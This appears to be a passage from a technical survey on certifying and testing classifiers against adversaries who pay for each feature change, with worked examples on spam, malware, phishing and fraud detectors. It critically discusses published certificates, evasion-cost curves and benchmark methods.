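Erdemir and colleagues certify networks against a budget chosen in advance, ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum z, which must lie between l and u, and outputs max(0, z). If l and u have the same sign, the output is a linear function of z. Otherwise, they let the output take any value that is at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. With l = −1 and u = 3, a unit with z = 1 outputs 1, but the relaxed version can output anything from 1 to 1.5.

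Finding the worst attack on the relaxed network is a linear program. The relaxed network can produce every output the real one can, so if no attack succeeds on it, none succeeds on the real network. Solving the dual problem backwards through the network gives a vector ν that acts like the weights of a linear classifier. The budget then lowers the guaranteed margin by ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖, measured in the dual norm. If each feature has a separate allowance of εs_j, this is ε·Σ_j s_j|ν_j|, the same penalty as for a linear classifier. The budget also affects the guaranteed margin indirectly, by widening the ranges from l to u.

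They tried this on 1,000 Twitter spammers with ε = 0.3, using one network trained with a uniform budget and one trained with a budget based on the covariance of legitimate accounts. The table shows the share of spammers they could certify for each network.

| Training budget | Certified against uniform limit | Certified against covariance-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Uneven | 43.0% | 81.3% |

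The two columns cover different sets of attacks, so the rise from 43% to 81% doesn't mean that the uneven limit gives almost twice as much protection. The sets can differ in size even when ε is the same. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, the covariance-based limit encloses 44% of the uniform limit's area, and the changes it leaves out are mostly those that go against the correlation. A proof is easier to obtain when it covers fewer attacks, and a spammer who doesn't mind breaking the correlation may use an attack that the proof doesn't cover.

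Networks within the same column can be compared fairly. Uneven training helped by about eight percentage points against the uniform limit but by only one point against the covariance-based limit, and that one-point gain is close to the variation between runs.

Two other uneven limits, based on importance, certified 75% and 78% of spammers on the unevenly trained network, which is hard to explain. By the published definitions, no entry of Ω exceeds 1 for these limits, so they permit every change that the uniform limit permits and more. They should have certified fewer spammers than the uniform limit did. The test may have used a different scaling from the one described.

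### Smoothing with unequal noise

Randomized smoothing, which returns the most common answer among noisy copies of an input, can certify almost any classifier because it uses only the answers. Suppose the noise on feature j is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_j, and a share of at least p of all possible noisy copies get the leading answer. For two classes, the formula given by Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, guarantees the same answer for every change δ with

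√(Σ_j (δ_j/σ_j)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The condition has the same form as the weighted squared budget, so a designer can match it to the adversary by making the noise on each feature proportional to that feature's susceptibility. With noise of 2 on a page's wording score, noise of 0.5 on its domain score and p = 97.7%, the right-hand side is 2. The certificate then covers a change of up to 4 in the wording score alone or 1 in the domain score alone. The designer estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

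*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same rescaling works for many kinds of noise. If a certificate for equal noise limits the size of δ, the certificate for unequal noise limits the size of the vector with entries δ_j/σ_j. The paper also gives the largest uniform budget that fits inside the new limit. This budget depends on the smallest σ_j, and in the phishing example it is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

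That number can make a well-matched certificate look poor. Equal noise of 1 with the same p would certify a uniform radius of 2, twice as large, but it wouldn't cover a change of 3 in the wording. Eiras and colleagues therefore call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains all of the other's. By this rule, neither phishing certificate is superior. A designer who knows the adversary can more usefully check whether the region contains everything in the rating table.

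Eiras and colleagues choose the noise separately for each input to make the certified region as large as possible. This greatly increased certified accuracy on images. However, the classifier sees a falsified input without the original and would choose new noise for it, so the proof based on the original input's noise no longer applies. They fix this by storing earlier certified regions and checking new ones against them, which takes memory and time. Setting the noise in advance from a rating table avoids the problem.

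Erdemir and colleagues tested smoothing on the Twitter data with changes averaging 2.8 in length. With equal noise on every feature, they certified 51.0% of samples for the uniformly trained network and 61.8% for the unevenly trained one. With noise shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts, they certified 66.5% and 90.1%. The two kinds of noise again protect against different attacks, but uneven training gives a large gain under both. Their formula understates the protection because it uses a chi distribution where the standard formula uses a normal distribution. For 31 features and p = 97.7%, it gives a radius of about 1.5 instead of 2.

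Gaussian noise makes little sense for categorical features. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives a joint certificate with one budget for the numerical features and another for the number of categorical changes. On census income data, the method certified over 30% of people at a numerical radius of 1.9 when no category could change, but nobody beyond a radius of 0.75 when two categories could change. It treats all features under the same budget alike, apart from their scaling.

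### Features that the adversary can only increase

Attackers can often add content to a malicious file but not remove any. A *monotonic* classifier's malware score never falls when a feature rises. If additions can only raise features, no number of them can make a detected file pass as benign. For a linear classifier, this guarantee requires nonnegative weights on the features the attacker can change. The other weights can have either sign.

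Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state this in terms of the changes an attacker can make to a program. They call a detector robust if none of those changes, alone or in sequence, can turn a "malicious" answer into a "harmless" one. They prove two propositions:

1. If the attacker's changes never lower any feature and the classifier is monotonic, the detector is robust.
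2. Every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features.

Whether a monotonic classifier resists added content can depend on how the designer measures the file. Suppose 30 of a file's 100 readable characters are of a suspicious kind. If the attacker adds 200 characters of other kinds, the count stays at 30 but the share falls from 30% to 10%. A monotonic classifier that uses the count resists this attack, while one that uses the share may not. Added content can also lower an average. *More Is Never Less* (2026) describes a detector that examines each text string in a file separately and keeps only the maximum of each value it computes. If two strings score 0.9 and 0.2, adding eight that score 0.1 lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.19 but leaves the maximum at 0.9.

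The second proposition shows that requiring monotonicity need not reduce accuracy any more than requiring robustness does. But it gives little help in finding the right features, because the proof constructs them from a robust detector that the designer would already need to have.

#### The loss in detection

A monotonic classifier can't treat a feature as evidence that a file is harmless if an attacker could add that feature. If harmless files usually contain help text and malicious ones don't, a linear detector would normally give help text a negative weight, but a monotonic one has to ignore it. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), an earlier monotonic detector of Windows malware by Íñigo Íncer Romeo and colleagues lost 13% in detection rate. That paper proposes a narrower requirement for PDFs, which applies only to insertions into malicious files.

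Gimenez and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic classifiers on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, and on a set of 40 features that they picked because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to reduce. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 correctly detected malicious files and counted the files that none of the attacks could disguise.

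| Features and classifier | AUC, ordinary | AUC, monotonic | Files that resisted, ordinary | Files that resisted, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 features, boosted trees | 92.3% | 76.2% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 40 features, neural network | 89.9% | 69.0% | 100% | 100% |
| EMBER, boosted trees | 97.5% | 92.7% | 75.0% | 73.5% |
| EMBER, neural network | 91.6% | 87.4% | 82.0% | 71.5% |

With the 40 features, the guarantee lowered AUC by 16 to 21 percentage points. The ordinary classifiers already withstood nearly all the attacks, so the protection it added was almost entirely against attacks that weren't in the test. With EMBER, the monotonic versions lost less AUC but were no more robust than the ordinary classifiers. Many EMBER features are shares that an attacker can lower by adding content, so the first proposition doesn't apply to them.

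#### Learning the right features from attacks

ERDALT, also by Gimenez and colleagues, tries to learn features that attacks can't lower. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the function CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, which may fool a monotonic classifier that uses the counts separately. The sum of the two counts doesn't change. ERDALT puts a linear layer in front of a monotonic network and trains it so that the feature changes from each known attack never lower any of the layer's outputs.

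If the attacker's possible changes form a finite list, and training ensures that none of them lowers any output of the linear layer, the classifier is certified against every combination of them. Because the layer is linear, the effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects, so a combination can't lower its outputs either. The score then can't fall, because the network that follows is monotonic. In practice, the designer has only a sample of attacks, so Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust and not certified.

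With 1,033 falsified examples to learn from, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER and 96% of the files resisted every attack, both better than the ordinary network. In the same test, a simpler method did better still. An ordinary random forest, trained on only the features that no known attack had lowered, had an AUC of 95.2% and no attack on it succeeded. But this forest isn't monotonic, so it has no guarantee even against the known changes.

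### When a few entries can take any value

Sometimes an adversary can change only k entries but can give them any value, as when an intruder controls a few sensors. If the entries are unbounded, changing one is enough to defeat any linear classifier that gives it some weight. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) proposes a defense called FilTrun, which discards some features in advance (*filtration*) and discards the most extreme contributions to each input's score (*truncation*).

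To truncate, the classifier computes each contribution w_jx_j, sorts them, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Suppose seven sensors contribute 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to a score that flags an intrusion when it is positive. The ordinary sum is 6. If the intruder changes the first contribution to −100, the sum falls to −96 and the classifier misses the intrusion. With k = 1, the truncated sum is 4.5 before the attack. After the attack, the classifier drops the −100 and the 1.5, which leaves 2.5, so it still flags the intrusion.

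The same reasoning gives an exact certificate. The intruder does the most harm by making the k largest contributions extremely negative. The classifier drops those, along with the next k largest, and adds up the remaining d − 2k. The alarm is therefore safe if the smallest d − 2k original contributions have a positive sum. In the example, this sum is 2.5 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and −0.5 for k = 3.

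#### The threshold near √d

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) shows how many falsified entries truncation can withstand among d equally informative entries with independent noise. Ignoring factors smaller than any power of d, the effect of the attack disappears as d grows if k, the number of falsified entries, grows more slowly than √d. If k grows faster than √d, no classifier can do better than guessing.

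The threshold is about √d altered entries because each entry carries little information about the class. If the total evidence from all d entries is fixed, an entry's average can differ between the two classes by only about 1/√d. Each entry then contributes about 1/√d to the evidence, so losing k entries matters little when k is well below √d. But the adversary can make an entry's distribution the same in both classes by altering it only about one time in √d. Doing this for every entry takes about √d alterations per input and leaves the input with no information about its class.

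With 10,000 entries the threshold would be near 100, but the result doesn't promise safety against 50 or even 5 changes at that size. The explicit bound in the 2021 paper puts the error for normally distributed entries at no more than

1/√(2 ln d) + P(Z > 1 − 16k·√(2 ln d)/√d)

where Z is a standard normal variable. For d = 10,000 and k = 1 this is 61%, which is worse than guessing. The certificate for individual inputs is more useful at realistic sizes.

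Filtration discards the most informative entries, which ordinary feature selection would keep. Suppose there are a million entries, and one has an average ten times as far from zero as the others. If the classifier uses that entry, the guarantee of Delgosha and colleagues covers up to roughly 100 falsified entries. Without it, the guarantee covers up to roughly 1,000, again leaving out smaller factors. Discarding the entry loses little, because the adversary would falsify it first and the others together hold nearly all the evidence.

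Choosing what to filter can take a lot of computation. In *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024) therefore study adversarial training of the truncated classifier's weights, which can set the weights of harmful entries to zero. They prove that, with enough training examples, the error under attack approaches that of the best truncated classifier. The result holds for any data distribution but assumes that training finds the weights with the fewest errors under the worst attack on each example.

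#### If each entry had its own cost

In all these results, the adversary can change any k entries. If some entries cannot be changed, truncation may needlessly drop a large contribution that nobody could have falsified. Suppose the intruder cannot reach the sensor that contributes 2 in the example. The designer can then add its contribution in full and truncate only the other six. With k = 1, the guaranteed score rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

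If the entries have different costs, a safe choice for k is the largest number of entries the adversary can afford if it buys the cheapest first. With costs of $10, $10, $20 and four of $50, a budget of $30 gives k = 2. This choice overstates the danger if the largest contributions come from the expensive entries. Finding the exact worst case is a knapsack problem, as it is for deletions with different costs.

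Immutable entries would also change the √d result. In the model with normally distributed entries, the error without an attack is about 16%. If the adversary can change only a quarter of the entries, a classifier that ignores that quarter has an error of about 19%, however many of those entries she falsifies. If she could choose from all the entries, the error would approach 50% once k was well above √d.

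## Testing the classifier against an adversary who pays for each change

A certificate gives a lower bound on the least an adversary must pay to get an input misclassified, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a designer proves that no set of changes costing $30 or less gets a fraudulent application accepted, then finds an attack that succeeds for $50. The minimum cost is more than $30 and at most $50. For many classifiers, the best lower bound designers can prove is close to zero, so they rely mostly on attacks.

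A test in which the adversary pays for each change can follow five steps:

1. Set the price of every change before training, and keep the same prices for the test.
2. Run the classifier on malicious inputs it has not seen, and attack only the ones it flags.
3. Make the attack respect the valid values of every feature, and the relationships between features, throughout the search.
4. Raise the adversary's budget in small steps, and record the lowest cost at which each input gets through.
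5. Report the share of inputs the classifier still catches at every budget, including those that no attack could disguise.

Setting the prices first stops a designer from making a classifier look safer by raising the price of whichever change defeats it. Attacking only flagged inputs, as Kireev and colleagues do when they measure success, separates evasion from ordinary mistakes, since a phisher does not need to pay to disguise a site that the filter already accepts. The designer also needs to report how many malicious inputs the classifier flags before the attack, because a filter that flags only the most blatant phishing sites may make those sites expensive to disguise while letting most phishing through.

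### From ten evasion costs to a curve

Suppose a detector flags ten phishing sites. Eight can be disguised to evade it, at minimal costs of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the other two cannot. The *survival rate* S(B) is the share of flagged inputs whose minimal evasion cost is more than B.

| Budget B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still caught, S(B) | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

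The detector still catches half the sites when the phisher can spend 2. The median of the eight finite costs is also 2, but it leaves out the two sites that are impossible to disguise. Suppose the designer improves the detector so that the sites costing 3, 4 and 8 become impossible to disguise as well. That protects half the sites at any budget, yet the median of the remaining five costs is still 2. The survival rate at a budget of 8, however, rises from 20% to 50%.

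Averaging the curve's height up to a maximum budget does count the safe sites, but the result depends on the maximum chosen. For the original ten sites, the average is 0.33 with a maximum of 18 and 0.43 with a maximum of 10.

Testing at one budget can also pick the wrong detector. If a rival detector has an evasion cost of 3 for all ten sites, it catches every site at a budget of 2. At a budget of 3 it catches none, while the first detector still catches four. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that such reversals are common among defended image classifiers. When they changed the budget, 17 defences on one standard image collection moved at least five places in the ranking.

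### Phishing sites priced by time

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues published the most complete test of this kind in March 2026, in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, of which 4,898 were phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, which they treat as taking the values −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate).

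They score each change by how long it takes to have an effect. A change a phisher can make within a day scores one unit, and one that takes several weeks scores four. The scale suits phishing because the median campaign lasts less than 21 hours, according to earlier research they cite.

| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Certificate, links on the page, hyphen in the domain name | 1 | 2 |
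| Semi-domain | Length of registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, traffic | 4 | 8 |

A stricter set of prices forbids raising an infrastructure feature to 1, since no phisher could do that within a short campaign. Under both sets, the phisher can only make features look more legitimate. He can't add misleading content or exploit faults in the software that measures the features, so a phisher who also had those abilities could do at least as well.

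Allagan and colleagues trained four ordinary models: logistic regression (a linear classifier), a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. They took 300 phishing test sites that all four models flagged and found the exact minimal evasion cost of each by *uniform-cost search*:

1. Put the original site on a list, with a cost of 0.
2. Take the cheapest version off the list and show it to the classifier.
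3. If the classifier accepts it, stop. Its cost is the minimal evasion cost.
4. Otherwise, add every version that differs from it by one more permitted change, with the total cost so far, and return to step 2.

The search examines versions in order of increasing cost, so the first one the classifier accepts has the lowest cost of any it would accept. Allagan and colleagues ended the search at a total cost of 18. With all 30 features, the search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site.

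Without an attack, all four models had an AUC of at least 0.979, where 1 is perfect. Yet the median evasion cost was 2 for every model, from the least accurate (92.7%) to the most accurate (96.5%). The two boosted-tree models still caught about a quarter of the sites at a budget of 2, but only 2% or 3% at a budget of 4.

Most of the disguises that took the least effort changed the same few features. Each model's three most frequently changed features accounted for between 82% and 96% of all the changes. For one of the boosted-tree models, these were all surface features: where the page's links lead, the state of its certificate and where its forms send their data.

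#### Leaving out features

Allagan and colleagues also trained the models on smaller sets of features. One set had eight features, mostly infrastructure features but also the certificate, and another had seven surface features.

| Features and prices | Accuracy | Median of finite costs | Changes on top three features | Sites never evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, ordinary | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 82–96% | 0% |
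| All 30, strict | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 78–98% | 0% |
| Eight, ordinary | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 97–100% | 0% |
| Eight, strict | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 98–100% | 0% for logistic regression, 17–19% for the others |
| Seven surface, ordinary | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 88–100% | 0% |

Under the ordinary costs, switching to the eight mostly high-cost features lowered accuracy by about six percentage points and did not raise the median cost of a disguise. Nearly every lowest-cost disguise began with a change to the certificate. When Allagan and colleagues set the cost of a certificate change at 3 per step instead of 1, the median rose to 3 with the eight features but stayed at 2 with all 30, because the phisher had other low-cost changes to make.

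The strict prices helped the three tree-based models on sites they had flagged even though the certificate was already good. The phisher had no cheap improvement left on these sites, and the prices ruled out the expensive ones. The median doesn't reflect this gain because it covers only the sites he could disguise. As in the example of ten sites, the protection appears at the end of the survival curve, which here flattens at about 18%.

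Every reported feature set includes at least one feature that is easy to falsify. A set of infrastructure features without the certificate would have shown how much accuracy a detector loses when the phisher has no easy feature to falsify.

#### Problems with the data and one summary figure

Some of the evasion costs may be too low, because not all the features have three values. OpenML, a public repository of datasets, lists only two values for at least six of them. For example, a domain name either contains a hyphen or doesn't, but the search by Allagan and colleagues lets a phisher change that feature to a neutral 0 at half the cost of removing the hyphen. The certificate feature does have three values, so the problem doesn't affect the most important change for the eight-feature models.

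The data are also old. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts them, links them to a paper from 2012, and Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the features omit many signals that modern detectors use. The high accuracy without an attack may not carry over to real traffic either. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), Dalton, Pargi and colleagues report that existing phishing datasets give overly optimistic results because of leakage between training and test data and because the proportions of phishing are unrealistic. Phishing sites make up 44% of the UCI dataset, a far larger share than people would encounter while browsing.

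Allagan and colleagues summarise each curve by its average height up to a budget of 18. Every change costs at least 1, so the curve stays at 100% until the budget reaches 1, and the average must be at least 1/18, or 0.056. The published averages for the seven surface features run from 0.042 to 0.049, which is too low to match the stated formula. The evasion costs and survival rates are safer to rely on than these averages.

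### How far the cost floor reaches

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness in phishing detection is "governed by feature economics rather than model complexity". They support this with a short proof. Let c_min be the price of the cheapest change to any feature. If a share α of the flagged sites can get past a classifier with one change at that price, then

P(minimal evasion cost ≤ c_min) ≥ α

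If α is at least one half, the median evasion cost can't exceed c_min. They call this limit a *cost floor* and argue that changing the model can't raise the evasion cost above it unless the features or prices also change.

The proof is correct, but it assumes most of its conclusion, namely that a share α of sites can already evade the classifier with one low-cost change. With all 30 features and ordinary prices, α was 0.31 at a price of 1, so the proof shows only that at least 31% of sites have an evasion cost of 1. It doesn't explain why the median was 2. It determines the median only for the seven surface features, where α was 0.62.

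The share α also depends on the classifier. With all 30 features, at least a quarter of the sites cost 1 to disguise from logistic regression, but no more than about a quarter did from the random forest. A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Take two features, the certificate x_1 and the domain age x_2, with the prices above, and a phishing site at (−1, −1). Both of these classifiers flag an input when its score is zero or more:

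| Classifier | Original score | Score after fixing the certificate (cost 2) | Cheapest disguise | Minimal evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3x_1 − x_2 | 4 | −2, accepted | Certificate to 1 | 2 |
| −x_1 − 3x_2 | 4 | 2, flagged | Certificate to 1 and age to 0 | 6 |

The features and prices are the same, but moving weight to the expensive feature triples the evasion cost. Moving weight this way can reduce accuracy. For example, a new, honest site with a good certificate, at (1, −1), passes the first classifier but fails the second.

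Any limit on evasion cost that holds for all classifiers must also take the legitimate sites into account. A classifier has to treat identical inputs alike, so if a phisher can copy a legitimate site's features at a cost of c, every classifier that accepts the legitimate site has an evasion cost of at most c for the phisher's site. Allagan and colleagues didn't report the minimum cost of turning each phishing site into such a copy, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from the features and how much from the models.

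They also trained all four models without using the prices. Ordinary training does not favor domain age over a certificate if the certificate separates the training examples better. The agreement among the four models is good evidence that switching from one standard model to another won't help, but it isn't evidence that cost-aware training must fail. Cost-aware training made it more expensive to evade the fraud and credit networks of Kireev and colleagues and the Twitter spam detectors of Chen and colleagues, described earlier. Nobody has yet reported the same test on these phishing data.

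### Invalid inputs can make a weak classifier look safe

A falsified loan application is no threat if the lender's software would reject it as impossible. Testers often deal with this by running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid results, but this can badly understate the danger. *FraudBench*, published in August 2026, measures the effect by attacking the same models in four ways:

- ignoring the rules of the data;
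- ignoring them during the attack and discarding invalid inputs afterwards;
- repairing each input after every step of the attack;
- repairing each input and also locking the features that the adversary can't change.

One repair corrects the monthly instalment on a loan. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month has an instalment of about $332 over 36 months and $222 over 60. If the attack changes the term from 36 to 60 months but leaves the instalment at $332, the record is impossible, so the repair sets the instalment to $222 and the attack continues with the corrected record.

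The table shows results for an undefended neural network, averaged over three runs. A valid flip is a changed answer on an input that obeys the rules. *PR-AUC* measures how well the detector ranks the bad cases above the good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.20 on the loans and 0.035 on the card transactions.

| Attack | Loans: valid flips | Loans: PR-AUC | Cards: valid flips | Cards: PR-AUC |
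|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.308 | | 0.433 |
| Rules ignored | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Invalid inputs discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Repaired at every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Repaired, with features locked | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

On the loan data, discarding invalid inputs left fewer than four successful attacks, so the network appeared almost unaffected. An attack that followed the validity rules from the start succeeded over 2,800 times and damaged the ranking as much as one that ignored them.

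Locking features increased the number of valid flips on the loans, apparently because it stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repairs didn't enforce. The repairs fixed the instalment but left other rules open to violation, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The locks don't seem to have made the attack any less effective. With repairs alone, 73.2% of the changed answers were valid, so the attack changed about 2,830 answers in total, nearly the same number as with the locks.

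On the card transactions, locking features cut the valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3. The detector evidently relied heavily on features the adversary could not change. Checking only whether the records were valid would have overstated the danger on this dataset.

The choice of method can also change which model looks best. In a separate, gradient-free attack on the card data, the neural network ranked first of three models and boosted trees last when the attack ignored the rules. Discarding invalid inputs afterwards reversed the order. Defences also perform differently under a realistic attack. With repairs and locks, adversarial training raised the network's PR-AUC on the loans from 0.105 to 0.316, while clipping extreme values didn't help.

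These counts are not survival rates, because *FraudBench* counts changed answers in either direction, and a fraudster has no use for an attack that gets an honest application refused. Its budget is also uniform, so it measures the effect of valid values and locked features but not of prices.

#### Discounting invalid attacks

Silva and colleagues' November 2026 comparison shows a related problem. Their tool, AURORA, can leave invalid inputs as they are and lower an attack's score according to how far the inputs moved. This reduced the share of changed answers from 81.8% to 0.12% for the image-style attack on their intrusion detector described earlier.

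Discounting those inputs is reasonable because nobody could send them. But the resulting robustness score is a badly misleading estimate of the detector's security, because the attack designed for tables changed most of the detector's answers with valid inputs. Silva and colleagues present the high robustness scores from unsuitable attacks as an example of how a user could misjudge a model.

### What CaFA measures

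Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, offer a general tool for attacking neural networks that classify tables. It reports three things:

- **Cost.** CaFA limits the largest change to any numerical feature, as a share of that feature's range, and then tries to reduce the number of features changed.
- **Feasibility.** The falsified input has to have valid values and obey rules that CaFA learns from the training data. For example, if all the links on a page are empty, 20% of them can't lead to other sites.
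- **Success.** The main figure is the share of test inputs that the network gets wrong after an attack that also satisfies the rules.

Successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of the features on average. This percentage is a useful measure of effort when the changes have no assigned prices, but it counts a new certificate and an older domain as one change each. A designer with a rating table would need to use the total price of the changes instead. The success rate is calculated over all test inputs, including those the network already misclassified, so it can count some ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

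The learned rules may accept an impossible attack or reject a possible one. On a bank's marketing data, they accepted 88.3% of genuine test rows and rejected 75.1% of rows that Ben-Tov and colleagues had made to break a known rule.

To check this on real pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 phishing sites from a public archive and tried to edit their code and addresses by hand to match the falsified features. They got about 55% of the sites past the detector with inconspicuous changes. Enforcing the learned rules worked no better than keeping the number of changed features low. The sample is very small, but few tests check whether anyone can build the falsified input.

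Testers who use CaFA also have to decide how to count inputs for which it finds no valid attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports accuracy only on the inputs that met the learned rules. Suppose an attack on 100 correctly classified inputs produces 20 valid falsified versions, and the classifier gets 10 of those wrong. Its accuracy on the valid versions is 50%, but the attack succeeded on only 10 of the 100 inputs. If the number of valid versions differs between two classifiers, their accuracies are measured on different sets of inputs.

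### When the attack misses the cheapest change

A test overstates a classifier's robustness when the simulated attack misses an easy way to evade detection. The most obvious example is an attack that only applies a fixed list of edits. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) describes a test on 5,000 web addresses with scripted changes such as substituted characters and altered subdomains. The detection rate stayed at or above 98.7% for every kind of change. But the script didn't search for edits that would lower this detector's score, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a phisher who keeps trying until something works.

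A search can also fail. One of the attacks that Silva and colleagues tried didn't change any answers, which helped raise AURORA's standard score, an average over all the attacks, to 65 out of 100. Counting only the most effective attacks gave 13. The lower score is the relevant one because an adversary can choose her method.

Their results also suggest that another attack missed some possible successes. It changed 9.4% of answers when any wrong answer would do, but 10.9% when the goal was one particular wrong answer. Any success at the second goal also counts as a success at the first, so a thorough search would have done at least as well on the first.

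Exact search avoids these problems but becomes slow when there are many features or when evasion is expensive, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Kireev and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which at each step makes the change that moves the score most per dollar. This rule can miss the best combination of changes, as with the deletions of different costs described earlier.

In tests, the greedy search usually found the lowest-cost disguise. Its median cost equaled the exact minimum and its average was 1.8 times as high, but for a few inputs the cost was more than 100 times the minimum. A designer can therefore use greedy search on the whole test set and exact search on a sample to see how far off the curve is. Limiting the number of queries had a modest effect in the phishing study. With 50 queries per site, one of the boosted-tree detectors caught 30% of sites at a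 budget of 2, compared with 22% under exact search.

Using several attacks can also give a better estimate of the evasion cost. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest successful change found for each input. Every success sets an upper limit on the evasion cost, so adding an attack can move the curve closer to the true one but never further away. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) takes a similar approach to tabular data, testing over 200 models with a combination of gradient and search attacks that respects the rules of the data. A fair comparison requires similar computing time for each attack, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that repeated restarts and parameter searches give some attacks an unfair advantage.

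The attack should also minimise the cost the designer cares about. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% for an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. The attack measures the size of a change by how important each feature is to the classifier, so the smallest change may not be the cheapest for an adversary.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, recommends raising the attacker's budget until the attack always succeeds. If the attack still fails with no limit, the tester has probably applied it incorrectly. This check needs adjusting when some features are immutable, because some inputs may then be impossible to disguise, whatever the budget. The tester can first make every feature changeable and remove the budget limit. If the attack still fails on inputs that could be changed to match an accepted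 one, the attack is at fault. Once the attack passes this check, the tester can restore both restrictions and run the real test.

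## What happens when the ratings are wrong

A designer who trains with uneven budgets based on bad ratings can end up worse off than if she had used no ratings. In the earlier three-classifier example, C was the best choice when the adversary could move feature 1 by 2 and feature 2 by 0.2, but its worst score fell to −0.6 when those limits were swapped, while A's worst score was 0.8 in both cases.

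### How far off a rating can be

For a linear classifier, the designer can calculate how large an error in a single rating would let a malicious input through. Each one-unit increase in the rating s_j lowers the worst score by ε|w_j|, so an input with a worst score of m stays flagged until s_j has grown by m/(ε|w_j|).

With ε = 1 and the original ratings, C has 1.2 points to spare. It fails once s_2 rises from 0.2 to 1.0, five times its rated value, or once s_1 rises from 2 to 4.4, 2.2 times its rated value. The designer should check most carefully the ratings with the least room for error, here s_1.

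A is no safer than C against this kind of error. It also fails when s_2 reaches 1.0, and s_1 only has to rise to 2.8. A does better only when one feature is easier to falsify than she thought and the other is harder.

### Training against several sets of ratings

If the designer can't settle on one rating table, she can list the plausible ones and train against whichever does the most damage. Call the set of plausible ratings U. For a linear classifier with a separate allowance for each feature, she chooses w and b to minimise

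max_{s ∈ U} (1/n)·Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + ε·Σ_j s_j|w_j|)

As before, she should drop the penalty for legitimate examples if the adversary falsifies only malicious ones. For any fixed s, the average loss is convex in w and b. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex, so standard methods still work. The loss is convex in s too, so a mixture of the listed tables never gives a higher loss than the worst table on the list.

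The shape of U matters a lot. If the designer lets each susceptibility range independently from 0.2 to 2, the worst case is always s = (2, 2), a uniform budget that none of the three classifiers withstands. This is the same as training with that one very pessimistic table. If she lists only (2, 0.2) and (0.2, 2), she uses her knowledge that only one of the features is easy to falsify. A then passes with 0.8 points to spare, and no other pair of positive weights that add up to 2 has a better worst case. Moving 0.1 of weight from feature 2 to feature 1 lowers the worst score to 0.72, and moving it the other way lowers it to 0.52.

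This caution gives A a smaller margin than C if the original ratings are right, 0.8 instead of 1.2. In hinge loss, A loses 0.2 under either table, while C loses nothing if the ratings are right and 1.6 if they are reversed. C therefore has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of a reversal is below one in eight. Training for the worst case does not take these probabilities into account, which is sensible if a single successful fraud could be ruinous, but less so if losses are small and frequent.

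In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) give algorithms for a broad family of cost functions. They prove that the classifier's worst-case performance approaches the best possible, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. This protection holds only if the true cost function lies in the assumed set, so the set has to be wide enough to plausibly contain it, but they advise against making it any wider.

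### When the adversary picks the easy features last

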